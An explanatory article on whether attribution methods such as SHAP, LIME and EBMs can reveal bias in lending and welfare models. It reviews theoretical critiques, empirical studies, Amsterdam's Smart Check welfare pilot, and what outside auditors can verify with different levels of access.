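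The table shows the main idea of the proof. If the three models are otherwise the same, their attributions for this applicant are identical, so any rule based on them must return yes with the same probability p for each model. The falling curve limits the rule's sensitivity to at most p, and the other two limit its specificity to at most 1 − p, so the sum of sensitivity and specificity is at most 100%, the same as for guessing.

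This argument assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine one behavior near the applicant with any behavior elsewhere, as neural networks can. It also assumes that the background data includes people outside the region near the applicant, because changing the curve there is what keeps the attribution the same.

The result also applies to identifying spurious features and to advising people on how to get a better decision. For instance, a negative attribution for debt does not prove that paying off some debt would raise an applicant's score.

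Linear models avoid this problem because their slope is the same everywhere. If the auditor knows that the age curve is a straight line, they can divide the attribution of −0.1 by the applicant's distance from the average age of 45 to get the correct slope of −0.01 per year. This fails only for a 45-year-old, whose attribution is zero whatever the slope. Other restrictions on the model can also help. If the bank never lets the curve rise with age, the auditor can rule out the rising curve in the table, but not the step at 45.

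Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem for continuous features, so it does not directly cover race or sex recorded as categories. If the auditor knows that the model is additive, they can work out the result of a flip test from the SHAP values of a yes-or-no feature. This no longer works if features can interact, as the two loan models with the same explanation show.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and SHAP may be more reliable on a model fitted to real data than on one built to defeat it. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets and reported the results as curves of sensitivity against specificity. They recommend first defining exactly what the user wants to know, then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs to find out. This approach can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

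Querying the model directly can take fewer runs than SHAP. For the 55-year-old, running the model at a few ages between 50 and 60 would be enough to tell the three curves apart. With ten features and 100 background records, computing exact SHAP values for one person would take about 100,000 runs.

### Relevant features with no attribution

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares SHAP values with a logic-based definition of importance. A set of features is sufficient if keeping the applicant's values for those features guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any one of its features is free to change. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

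In the direct model, belonging to group 1 is sufficient for approval, and so is owning a home. Both features are therefore relevant for a home owner from group 1.

One of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples can be adapted to lending. Suppose a bank approves people from group 1 if they own a home, and people from group 0 if they have a long credit record. An applicant from group 1 has both. If all combinations of the three features are equally common, SHAP attributes 0.375 of the decision to home ownership, 0.125 to the credit record and nothing to group. Yet group determines which test the bank applies. Group is relevant because it and home ownership form a minimal sufficient set, meaning that together they guarantee approval and neither does alone.

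Flipping this applicant's group membership would also reveal no reliance on it, because they pass both tests. The auditor would need to flip it for other applicants, and the decision would change for everyone who passes only one test.

An irrelevant feature can also have a large attribution. *Explainability is Not a Game*, a magazine article on the same research, describes a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities its students will take up. The prediction for honors students is always 1. Among other students, it is 7 for arts students from urban households, 4 for arts students from elsewhere and 0 for everyone else.

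For an honors student in the sciences from an urban household, honors status alone guarantees the prediction. Yet SHAP gives honors status an attribution of zero, the urban household 0.08 and the field of study −0.5. Lowering the predictions of 7 and 4 to 3 and 2 raises the attribution of honors status to 0.28, although no honors student's prediction changes. As with the age curves, the attribution depends on how the model treats people very different from the person in question.

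To find out how common such problems are, Huang and Marques-Silva checked every possible yes-or-no rule based on four yes-or-no features. In more than 99% of the rules, an irrelevant feature could have a non-zero SHAP value. In more than 55%, an irrelevant feature could outrank a relevant one, but it could have the largest value in only 1.9%. They also prove that rules of this last kind exist for any number of features from four up. These percentages are weak evidence about credit models, because most of the possible rules look nothing like one a bank would use.

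### Replies in defense of SHAP

In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) quote a reply to their criticism that points to SHAP's contribution to discoveries in science and business, and to more than 34,000 citations of the original SHAP paper. They answer, correctly, that popularity cannot establish rigor. But a method can still help scientists find promising variables even if it sometimes assigns zero attribution to an important one.

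Another objection is that the examples might be rare, hand-picked cases. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) acknowledges this objection and a second one, that the early examples treated categories as numbers. The critics have since constructed models whose numerical outputs change smoothly with the inputs, and SHAP still gives zero to the feature that determines the result.

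*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that a very important feature can get a SHAP value of zero while a useless one gets the largest value. The most persuasive reply is that SHAP explains why a prediction differs from the average, while relevance concerns what guarantees the prediction, so a feature can matter for one and not the other. This reply defends SHAP's mathematics, but it also means that a zero isn't evidence that the model ignores a feature, which is how an auditor would want to read it.

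*On Correcting SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) traces the problem to the way SHAP assigns a value to each set of features, not to the Shapley formula itself. The critics' preferred replacement gives a set a value of 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 if it doesn't, then applies the usual formula. With this change, a feature gets zero only if it is irrelevant. For the applicant with a long credit record in the interaction model, only G and R together guarantee approval, so each gets 0.5.

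The new scores are never negative, so an audit can't use them to tell whether belonging to a group helped or hurt the applicant. For complicated models, nuSHAP, the researchers' software, uses only a sample of cases to check whether a set of features is sufficient. A zero then means only that the feature was irrelevant within that sample.

Non-zero attributions can also be misread. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes research showing that both LIME and SHAP give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model correct another input. Suppose two groups repay loans equally often, but one group's incomes are under-reported. A model could use group membership to correct the incomes. Group membership would then have a non-zero attribution, which would correctly show that the model uses it, but not that one group repays less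 often. Removing group membership from the model could make it less fair to the group with under-reported incomes.

### Age brackets and merged racial categories

An attribution also depends on how the developer records a feature before fitting the model. Hwang and colleagues tested this with census records of 46,144 people in Virginia. They changed how they recorded age or race, and each time fitted a new boosted-tree model to predict who earned more than $50,000.

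Grouping ages into five or ten brackets moved age by as many as 20 places in some people's attribution rankings. Such a large change is possible with only eight features because the models used a separate column for each category of job, education and so on. When exact age had been a person's most important feature, grouping often lowered age by three to five places. With more brackets, age's average attribution rose again.

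The researchers also replaced the four racial categories (White, Black, Asian and other) with two: a single category and "the rest". Race's average attribution fell in every version. Recording only whether a person was White lowered the average slightly but greatly reduced the share of people for whom race was the most important feature. Recording only whether a person was Asian lowered both considerably. Race still ranked first for a few people in that version, and its average attribution among them was higher than with all four categories.

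Because the models changed along with the categories, a lower attribution may reflect a real change in how the model treats people. Suppose 60% of applicants belong to race A, 20% to B and 20% to C, race is unrelated to the other inputs, and a bank's model subtracts 0.3 from the scores of B. Race then has an attribution of −0.24 for an applicant from B. If the bank merges A and B and refits the model to the old scores, that attribution falls to −0.015. The lower value is accurate for the new model, which treats A and B alike.

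The result would be different if the inputs included a proxy for B. The new model could shift much of the penalty onto the proxy, and the attribution of race would still be small. The auditor should therefore measure the approval gap using the original categories, even if the model no longer has them. The auditor should also ask why the bank chose its categories, since a company could pick them to hide its reliance on race.

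### When explanation methods disagree

An auditor might hope to confirm a small attribution by using a second method. For the applicant from group 1 with a long credit record, the methods give the following results for G in the interaction model:

| Method | Result for G |
|---|---|
| Flip test | +0.20 |
| LIME, narrow kernel (width 0.40) | +0.17 |
| LIME, default kernel | −0.14 |
| SHAP, compared with everyone | 0 |
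| SHAP, compared with group 0 | 0 |
| SHAP, compared with applicants with long credit records | +0.10 |
| EBM, G's own effect | −0.10 |
| EBM, G's own effect plus the pair table | +0.10 |

The results differ because each method compares the applicant with different people or handles the interaction differently, not because any of them was miscalculated. Two versions of SHAP give zero, but their agreement doesn't prove that the sensitive feature had no effect on the score. Only the flip test directly shows whether this applicant would have had a different score in the other group.

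Létoffé and colleagues measured how much changing the definition alters feature rankings on real data. They compared SHAP with nuSHAP on 11 combinations of dataset and model, using the same sampled inputs for both methods. Their measure of agreement runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most weight to the top few features.

For logistic regression on the Adult census data, the average agreement over 50 people was 0.37 or 0.31, depending on whether the SHAP values were ranked with or without their signs. Individual results ranged from 0.05 to 0.96, so the average is of little use for judging any one person's explanation.

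The average correlation between the two methods was 0.84 for a decision tree on a small dataset of iris flowers, but close to zero for a neural network that recognized handwritten digits. The choice of method therefore matters much more for some models than for others, and Létoffé and colleagues go too far in concluding that there is essentially no correlation.

### Checks to run before reporting no reliance

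If a sensitive feature has a small or zero attribution, these checks can reveal what the attribution missed:

| Check | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| Flip the feature for a random sample of applicants, not just the person who complained | Reliance that cancels out in SHAP, or that affects only other people |
| Repeat the flips after changing one other feature, such as credit record | Effects that reverse for different kinds of applicants |
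| For age, run the model at several nearby values | A local effect that the attribution does not show |
| Run SHAP on decisions as well as scores, with a narrower background | Zeros that depend on the output or comparison group |
| Recalculate group outcomes using the original, unmerged categories | Differences hidden by merging groups |
| Measure the approval gap and test the other inputs for proxies | Proxy reliance, which flip tests and interventional SHAP values for the sensitive feature cannot detect |

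## How well the tools have found unfairness in tests and in use

With real data, researchers compare attributions with measured gaps between groups or with the results of flip tests, because they have no known formula to check against. SHAP and LIME have often broadly agreed with these measures, but they have also missed large gaps.

### Sex and race in census data

Papanikou and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on random forests that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. They used the Adult data, which covers 48,842 people from 1994, and 2023 census data on 203,278 people in California and 20,970 in Louisiana. For each group, they explained 100 predictions of a high income (50 in Louisiana) and averaged the attributions for sex and race.

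The table compares men with women and White people with Black people. A positive number favors men or White people.

| Data and feature | Gap in rate of high-income predictions | Difference in mean attribution, LIME | Difference in mean attribution, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.165 | 0.132 | 0.014 |
| California, sex | 0.108 | 0.116 | 0.076 |
| Louisiana, sex | 0.256 | 0.216 | 0.194 |
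| Adult, race | 0.099 | 0.002 | −0.092 |
| California, race | 0.137 | 0.030 | 0 |
| Louisiana, race | 0.261 | 0.095 | 0.085 |

Louisiana had the largest gaps and the largest differences in attribution. In an extra test on the COMPAS data, men got favorable predictions less often than women, and both methods gave sex a negative attribution for men. The researchers conclude that unequal outcomes and unequal attributions tend to occur together.

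The results for race are weaker evidence for this. In California, the race gap was larger than the sex gap, but SHAP found no difference in the attribution to race. On Adult, the difference in SHAP values for race favored Black people, although the model predicted high incomes for them less often. An auditor who looked only at the SHAP values for race would have missed both gaps.

LIME and SHAP also disagreed about sex on Adult by a factor of nine. Their different baselines account for only a factor of two.

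The rest may arise because LIME's default explanations are not very local. On Adult, LIME's difference for sex was 0.13 among both correct and incorrect predictions of a high income. SHAP's was 0.032 among correct predictions and 0.004 among incorrect ones.

Explaining only the favorable predictions is a weakness of the design. In the proxy model, everyone the bank approves owns a home, so home ownership has an attribution of 0.2 for approved applicants in both groups. The comparison would show no difference between the groups, even though their approval rates differ by 80 percentage points. An auditor also has to explain the refusals to find out which features produce a gap.

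The study also can't show how often the methods raise false alarms, because every model in it had a significant gap. The researchers checked the feature rankings by replacing features with their averages, starting with the most important. Predictions fell faster in this order than in random order. This is evidence that the top-ranked features matter to the model, but it doesn't test whether the importance assigned to sex or race is correct.

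### Removing sex or race from the model

Papanikou and colleagues then fitted each model again without sex, and once more without race.

| Data and removed feature | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.165 | 0.152 | 0.013 |
| California, sex | 0.108 | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Louisiana, sex | 0.256 | 0.129 | 0.127 |
| Adult, race | 0.099 | 0.102 | −0.003 |
| California, race | 0.137 | 0.124 | 0.013 |
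| Louisiana, race | 0.261 | 0.155 | 0.106 |

Removing the sex feature halved the gap in Louisiana but reduced it by only 8% in the Adult dataset. Removing race from Adult slightly widened the gap. Accuracy fell by at most three percentage points.

The explanations helped show why the gap on Adult persisted. When sex was removed, the attributions of marital status and relationship rose. The relationship feature reveals many people's sex because its values include husband and wife. The California and Louisiana data did not include this feature, which may be one reason why removing sex had more effect there.

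SHAP's small value for sex on Adult did not reflect the size of the gap, but it was a good indication of how little the gap would shrink if sex were removed. Across all six cases, SHAP's differences in attribution have the same order as the reductions in the gap, apart from one tie. LIME's do not, since its second-largest difference was for sex on Adult. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because interventional SHAP measures direct reliance on a feature, and removing the feature ends only direct reliance.

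### Group words in hate speech detection

A text classifier can react to words that refer to a group, even though its input has no column for race or sex. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested 16 variants of explanation methods, including KernelSHAP but not LIME, on language models that detect hate speech in online comments.

For each comment, the researchers ran a flip test, replacing the words for one group with words for another and recording how much the model's confidence in its original verdict changed. They also recorded the largest attribution, ignoring sign, that the explanation gave to any group word. If the explanations work, comments with large attributions should also have large changes in the flip test.

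The table shows the correlation between the two for comments that mention race. BERT is a small model the researchers trained for the task, and Qwen3-4B is a larger one they prompted with written instructions.

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, which hides one word at a time | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Size of the gradient, the model's sensitivity to small changes in each word's internal representation | 0.50 | 0.32 |
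| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

KernelSHAP was a weak guide to unfair predictions by BERT and almost useless for Qwen3-4B, possibly in part because of how the researchers ran it. It took less than half as long per comment as occlusion, which runs the model only once per word, so it probably tried few combinations of words and gave noisy estimates. Occlusion also had an advantage because the researchers measured unfairness by replacing group words, which is similar to hiding them.

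Even a modest correlation can help an auditor decide which predictions to examine first. Wang and colleagues split 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions in half by the size of the gradient for group words. Replacing the group words changed the model's confidence by an average of 5.0 percentage points in the half with larger gradients and 0.1 points in the other.

None of the attribution methods could reliably identify the fairest model. Wang and colleagues compared several versions of each language model, most of them trained or instructed in ways meant to reduce bias. They ranked the versions by the average attribution of group words, and separately by the average result of flip tests on a few hundred comments. The flip tests better predicted the ranking on new comments, and did so perfectly for the models that worked from instructions. The researchers suggest that efforts to reduce bias also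 change how a model's attributions behave, which makes attributions from different versions hard to compare.

The flip tests and the explanations need the same list of group words, so an auditor who can run the model has little reason to choose a model by its attributions. But neither approach did better than chance at predicting differences between groups in accuracy or error rates. An auditor who cares about error rates has to measure them separately, on enough comments to get a stable estimate.

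In a small test, human annotators looked at explanations of 48 predictions and rated how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.25 with the flip tests when the explanations came from KernelSHAP, and 0.43 when they came from the best method, a version of occlusion that ignores signs.

### A racial gap with almost no attribution for race

*FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) describes a code editor extension that checks a dataset for bias before a developer builds a model. The extension trains a small neural network on the data and explains the network with SHAP and LIME. On the Adult data, the average absolute SHAP value of race was only 0.010 in log-odds, compared with 0.891 for education and 0.690 for age. Yet the network's demographic parity ratio for race was 0.564, meaning one racial group got high-income predictions only 56%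 as often as the other. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact.

Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari suggest that race affects the predictions through proxies. This is more likely than another possible explanation for the low SHAP value, which is that average absolute attributions shrink when one group is small. If 85% of people belonged to one group and race did not interact with other features, a value of 0.010 would mean that changing a person's race moved the prediction by about 0.04 in log-odds, or at most one percentage point, which is far too little to produce such a ratio.

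The ratio is approximate because the software splits people into two groups at a numerical cutoff. The researchers acknowledge that this does not suit a feature with more than two categories, and race has five in this data. The results are also for the extension's own network, so a developer's final model could behave differently.

The extension's measure of discrimination against individuals is less reliable. It changes a person's sensitive features, averages the predicted probabilities and calculates the entropy of that average. Entropy reflects uncertainty and here runs from 0 to 1 bit. The measure counts anything above 0.1 bits as discrimination. An applicant who scores 0.7 in the proxy model gets 0.88 bits, although changing G doesn't affect the score. The measure therefore counts ordinary uncertainty as discrimination. This probably explains why it classified every tested person in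 a German credit dataset as a victim of discrimination, even though changing their sensitive features usually made little difference to the prediction.

### Explanations after a fairness constraint

Developers can also train a model to treat groups more equally, and this may change its explanations. Anderson and Visweswaran measured the effect on models that predict reoffending (using the COMPAS data), urinary tract infections in children, and major bleeding in patients on blood thinners. They fitted four types of model to each dataset, first normally and then with a constraint that pushed the error rates for Black and non-Black people closer together.

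The constraint worked well where the original gaps were large. In the COMPAS data, the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates fell from 0.31–0.40, depending on the model, to 0.03–0.07. The table shows the rank correlation between SHAP's feature orderings before and after the constraint.

| Model | Urinary infection | COMPAS | Bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
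| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The infection data has seven features, so a correlation of 0.96 means that two neighboring features swapped places. The neural network's ranking changed much more, especially for Black children, for whom the correlation was 0.57. However, that network detected 53% of infections before the constraint and only about 1% afterward. A model that flags nobody has equal error rates in every group, but it is useless for diagnosis, and its new explanations are of little interest.

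The results for logistic regression on the COMPAS data matter more for audits because the difference in error rates fell sharply while the feature ranking hardly changed. Accuracy fell by only one percentage point. An auditor who compared the two rankings would not have known that one model was much fairer than the other by this standard.

Anderson and Visweswaran also tested whether each pair of rankings had a correlation significantly different from zero, and described the rankings as different when it did not. But a non-significant correlation doesn't prove that the rankings differ, particularly with seven features. The correlations themselves are better evidence, though they come from three datasets and one kind of constraint, so other constraints could have larger or smaller effects.

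### Amsterdam's welfare model

The city of Amsterdam used an EBM when it tried to build a fair model for predicting which welfare applications needed investigation. It began designing the system, called Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers had been choosing which applications to investigate, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes, so an unnecessary investigation burdens the applicant. The city wanted to run fewer investigations, find errors in a higher share of them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

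The city had reason to be careful because a national algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The model had 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. It had considered using year of birth, but dropped it after a council of benefit recipients and their advocates objected. The council still opposed the project and in March 2022 asked the city to stop it.

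The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out two problems with this data. Caseworkers had decided whom to investigate, and their labels were partly subjective, so the model could learn their biases. Also, more than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

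### Bias against non-Dutch applicants

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts checked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, later obtained the model and had the city run further tests on its confidential data. The original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants very differently:

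| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate: share flagged among those who did not need investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged people as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False discovery rate: share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

A false positive here harms the applicant, unlike in the loan models, because it leads to an unnecessary investigation. The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harsher on Dutch applicants by the fourth, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

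The measures conflict because applicants in the two groups were labelled as needing investigation at different rates. The percentages imply rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants.

To spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, the city chose to equalize the false positive share, which is the share of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged. Because the groups differed in this way, equal shares would still have left non-Dutch people with correct applications at greater risk. If the share had been 15% in both groups, the model would have flagged 28% of the Dutch applicants who did not need investigation and 37% of the non-Dutch ones.

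The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city tested its caseworkers too, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Reweighting and the pilot

To correct the bias against migrants, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western ones. It did the opposite for the other applications. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants.

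Lighthouse Reports found that the correction substantially increased the difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, as well as the difference in false discovery rates. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants overall would not guarantee fair treatment of, for example, migrant women.

The city stated on the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and made the data behind each flag transparent. In a pilot in the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model.

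The bias then reversed, with the model more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that the number of investigations increased, but the chance that an investigation found a problem barely changed.

openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more favorable account. It reports that the final evaluation found fewer false positives than under the old method and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports relied on totals from the city, which could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, so outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement.

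Chance may account for some of the reversal. Suppose the pilot included 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 22% of the women and 18% of the men. Women would then be 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, but the 95% confidence interval for that increase would run from about 0% to 49%. A pilot this size could detect a large bias but not rule out a moderate one.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. The Pulitzer Center notes that the city went back to relying on its caseworkers, although the city's own tests had found them biased as well.

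### What the model's curves could have added

Anyone with access to Smart Check could see how each feature affected the risk score, but the evidence of bias came from comparing flags and errors between groups. A curve for the number of addresses shows how much having several addresses raises the score, but not who has several addresses or whether those people's applications contain more errors.

The curves could still have helped the city find the source of the gap. It had applicants' nationalities for testing, so it could have averaged each feature's contribution separately for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Suppose having three or more addresses added 0.5 to an applicant's log-odds, and 40% of non-Dutch applicants but only 20% of Dutch applicants had that many. The feature would account for 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 of the gap in average log-odds. Repeating the calculation for every curve and pair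 table would divide the whole gap exactly among the features and pairs, without SHAP or LIME. The city could then have asked whether the features with the largest shares predicted errors well enough to justify their effect.

Comparing the curves before and after reweighting would also have shown which other applicants, such as parents, to check for new bias before the pilot began. Nationality was not an input, so reweighting could reduce the bias against migrants only by changing how the model used its inputs for everyone.

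The curves alone could not have predicted the reversal, because they stayed the same when the city moved the reweighted model from old applications to live ones. The reversal could have come from a change in the mix of applicants, from the investigators' judgments or from chance. If each group's average contributions had also stayed the same, a change in the applicants' features would have been an unlikely cause, and the city could have concentrated on the investigators' judgments and the small sample.

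Biased labels would have been harder to detect. If caseworkers had been quicker to find fault with people who moved often, the curve for addresses would have risen just as if those people had really made more mistakes. To tell the difference, the city would have needed investigators to check a random sample of applications without knowing the applicants' backgrounds or risk scores.

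## Auditing a model that someone else controls

Most of the checks so far assume that the auditor can run the model, choose the data and calculate the explanations. An outside auditor may depend on the owner for all three. The owner's interests also differ from the auditor's, because a refused applicant could use an accurate explanation as evidence of discrimination. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that an owner can make a discriminatory model's LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. An outside auditor therefore needs some way to verify the owner's explanations, or enough access to audit the model without them.

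### Checking explanations against other people's decisions

An applicant with only one decision and one explanation can't verify either, but a group of applicants can pool theirs and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many cases this takes. In its setup, the auditor gets a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and the owner's explanation for each, but can't choose which cases to submit.

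The check treats an explanation as a claim about similar cases, made up of a region around the case and a simple rule that should match the model's decisions inside that region. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refuses people with incomes below $30,000 and debts above $10,000. The auditor finds everyone in the sample who meets both conditions and counts how many the bank approved. If 2% of applicants meet the conditions, a sample of 1,000 contains about 20. If the bank approved three of those 20, the rule is wrong about 15% of the time.

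This error rate is the explanation's local loss:

local loss = P(rule's decision ≠ model's decision | case is in the region).

The auditor chooses the largest acceptable loss, γ, and estimates the share of explanations that reach or exceed it. The average loss would be less informative, because a few useless explanations could produce the same average as many mediocre ones.

Locality (λ) is the share of the population in the smallest region that any explanation uses. If a region contained only the applicant, the rule would be perfectly accurate but would provide no information beyond the decision itself. Small regions also leave the auditor with few cases to check.

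Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove an upper and a lower bound on the number of cases. Let ε₁ be the relative error the auditor tolerates in the threshold γ, and ε₂ the error in the estimated share. Apart from constants and logarithms, the auditor can succeed with

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, by using half of the sample to check the explanations in the other half. With γ = 0.1, ε₁ = 0.2 and λ = 0.01, the second term is 250,000.

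The lower bound shows that no auditor can do much better in the worst case. For any auditing method, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the number of cases is below roughly

1/(ε λ^(1 − cε)),

where ε is the larger of the two tolerances and c is a constant. When the tolerances are small, both bounds grow in proportion to 1/λ, so halving the smallest region roughly doubles the number of cases.

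The lower bound assumes that at least one feature varies continuously, so it doesn't apply to the three loan models. Their data contains only eight kinds of applicant, and the rarest kinds each make up 2.5% of the population. A sample of 300 would almost certainly include all eight.

### Why more features require more cases

Suppose a model's features are independent, and each explanation covers a region that includes half the applicants on each feature. With two features, the region contains a quarter of all applicants, and each additional feature halves that share.

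| Features | Share of applicants in the region | Sample needed to find about 20 of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 80 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 640 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 20,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 21 million |
| 30 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 21 billion |

Real features are usually correlated, which slows this growth. A region also doesn't have to restrict every feature. The bank's rule about income and debt covers the same share of applicants no matter how many other columns the model uses. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that auditors can check anchors on tables with few features.

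In other cases, an accurate explanation has to be very local. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data on three nested spheres, where the model makes one decision on the inner and outer spheres and the opposite decision on the middle one. A linear rule can't match the curve of the spheres across a large region. For a case on the outer sphere, a linear rule for a round region either gets at least a sixth of the cases in that region wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. That limit is about 1 in 20,000 with 10 features and 1 in 1.2 billion with 20.

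LIME matches this framework only loosely, because its weights fade gradually instead of stopping at a boundary. At the default settings for tabular data, its region is effectively large, so an auditor would have plenty of cases to check. But LIME's fit is often mediocre, and an honest explanation could fail the check for that reason alone. SHAP is outside the framework because its values don't imply a rule for other applicants. An auditor can check that the values add up to the right total, but many different sets of values have the same total.

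Passing the check also doesn't show that an explanation is complete. Suppose the bank uses the direct model and tells refused applicants that it turns down people who don't own a home. This is true of 90% of non-owners, so an auditor who tolerates a 15% error rate would accept it. But the exceptions all belong to group 1, which is evidence that the model relies on group membership. An auditor who knows people's groups should therefore also compare the rule's errors between groups.

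### What each level of access can establish

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, and that a third-party auditor needs more access, perhaps to the full model or its training data. They leave open what kind of access would be enough.

Letting the auditor choose the queries would by itself remove much of the difficulty. The auditor could make up 300 cases inside a tiny region and submit them, instead of waiting for real applicants who fall within it. The size of the region would no longer matter, although some of the made-up cases might be unrealistic.

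| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and explanations that applicants share | Whether the explanations contradict the decisions | How the model treats people who didn't share theirs |
| Queries that the auditor chooses | Direct reliance, and the auditor's own LIME and SHAP values | Outcomes for real applicants, and whether the deployed model gave the answers |
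| Applicants' data, with decisions, group membership and repayment | Approval gaps, error rates and which inputs could be proxies | How the model would treat the same person with different inputs |
| Model weights and code | Which features the model can use, and its output for any input | Outcomes, unless the auditor also has applicants' data |
| Training records | Who is missing from the data, and how the owner produced the labels | Whether the deployed model came from these records |

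An auditor with a deeper level of access still needs the others. An auditor with the proxy model's formula, 0.3 + 0.4H, can prove that the model ignores group membership. But the formula doesn't show who owns homes, so the auditor can't calculate the approval gap without data on applicants. An auditor with only the decisions and applicants' groups could measure the gap, but would need further evidence to tell whether group membership itself affects the decisions.

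An auditor with access to the weights and code can also rule out direct reliance on group membership completely if the code shows that it is not an input, whereas flip tests can only show that such reliance is unlikely.

An auditor who could query the model and had applicants' data would be able to answer most of the questions in a bias audit, and the owner could keep the weights secret. Training records matter most when the auditor doubts the labels, as in Amsterdam. The city disclosed its welfare model to journalists, but they still had to rely on the city to run tests on its confidential data.

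### Keeping the audit independent

The auditor should draw the background data and calculate the explanations, because the background data and kernel width can change an attribution's size or even its sign. If privacy rules keep the data inside the bank, the auditor can fix the sampling method, software version and settings in advance, then supervise the calculation on the bank's computers. The bank should not know which applicants the auditor will select.

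The auditor also needs evidence that the audited model is the one the bank uses. The auditor can collect decision letters for a random sample of applicants, run the audited model on the same inputs, and compare the decisions. If the two models disagree about more than 1% of applicants, 300 letters give at least a 95% chance of finding a disagreement, by the same calculation as for flip tests. The letters should come from the applicants themselves or from records the bank made before it knew about the audit.

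A digital fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from the model file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The bank can store the fingerprint with each decision, so that the auditor can see when the model changed and test the new version. The auditor can rely on the fingerprints only if the system that records them is reliable.

### Proving that an explanation was computed as promised

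A bank may refuse to show anyone its model because the weights are a trade secret. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets the bank prove it ran LIME correctly on a fixed model without revealing the weights.

The system uses two cryptographic tools. A commitment is a published code that binds the bank to one set of weights but doesn't reveal them. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct while keeping its private inputs secret. ExpProof combines them as follows:

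1. The bank publishes a commitment to the model's weights. LIME's settings are either public or covered by a commitment too.
2. An applicant submits their details and a random number.
3. The bank combines that number with a secret one it committed to earlier, and uses the result to draw LIME's artificial applicants. Neither side can therefore choose which ones LIME uses.
4. The bank returns the prediction, the explanation and a proof.
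5. The applicant's software checks the proof against the commitment.

Repeating all of LIME's calculations inside a proof would be slow. For the regression, the bank therefore proves only that the coefficients are very close to optimal, which is easier than finding them.

In tests on three datasets, creating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors. Checking it took at most 0.12 seconds, and the proof was about 13 kilobytes. The bank therefore does almost all of the computation. At 1.5 minutes each, 100,000 explanations would take one such server 104 days, although a bank could use several servers.

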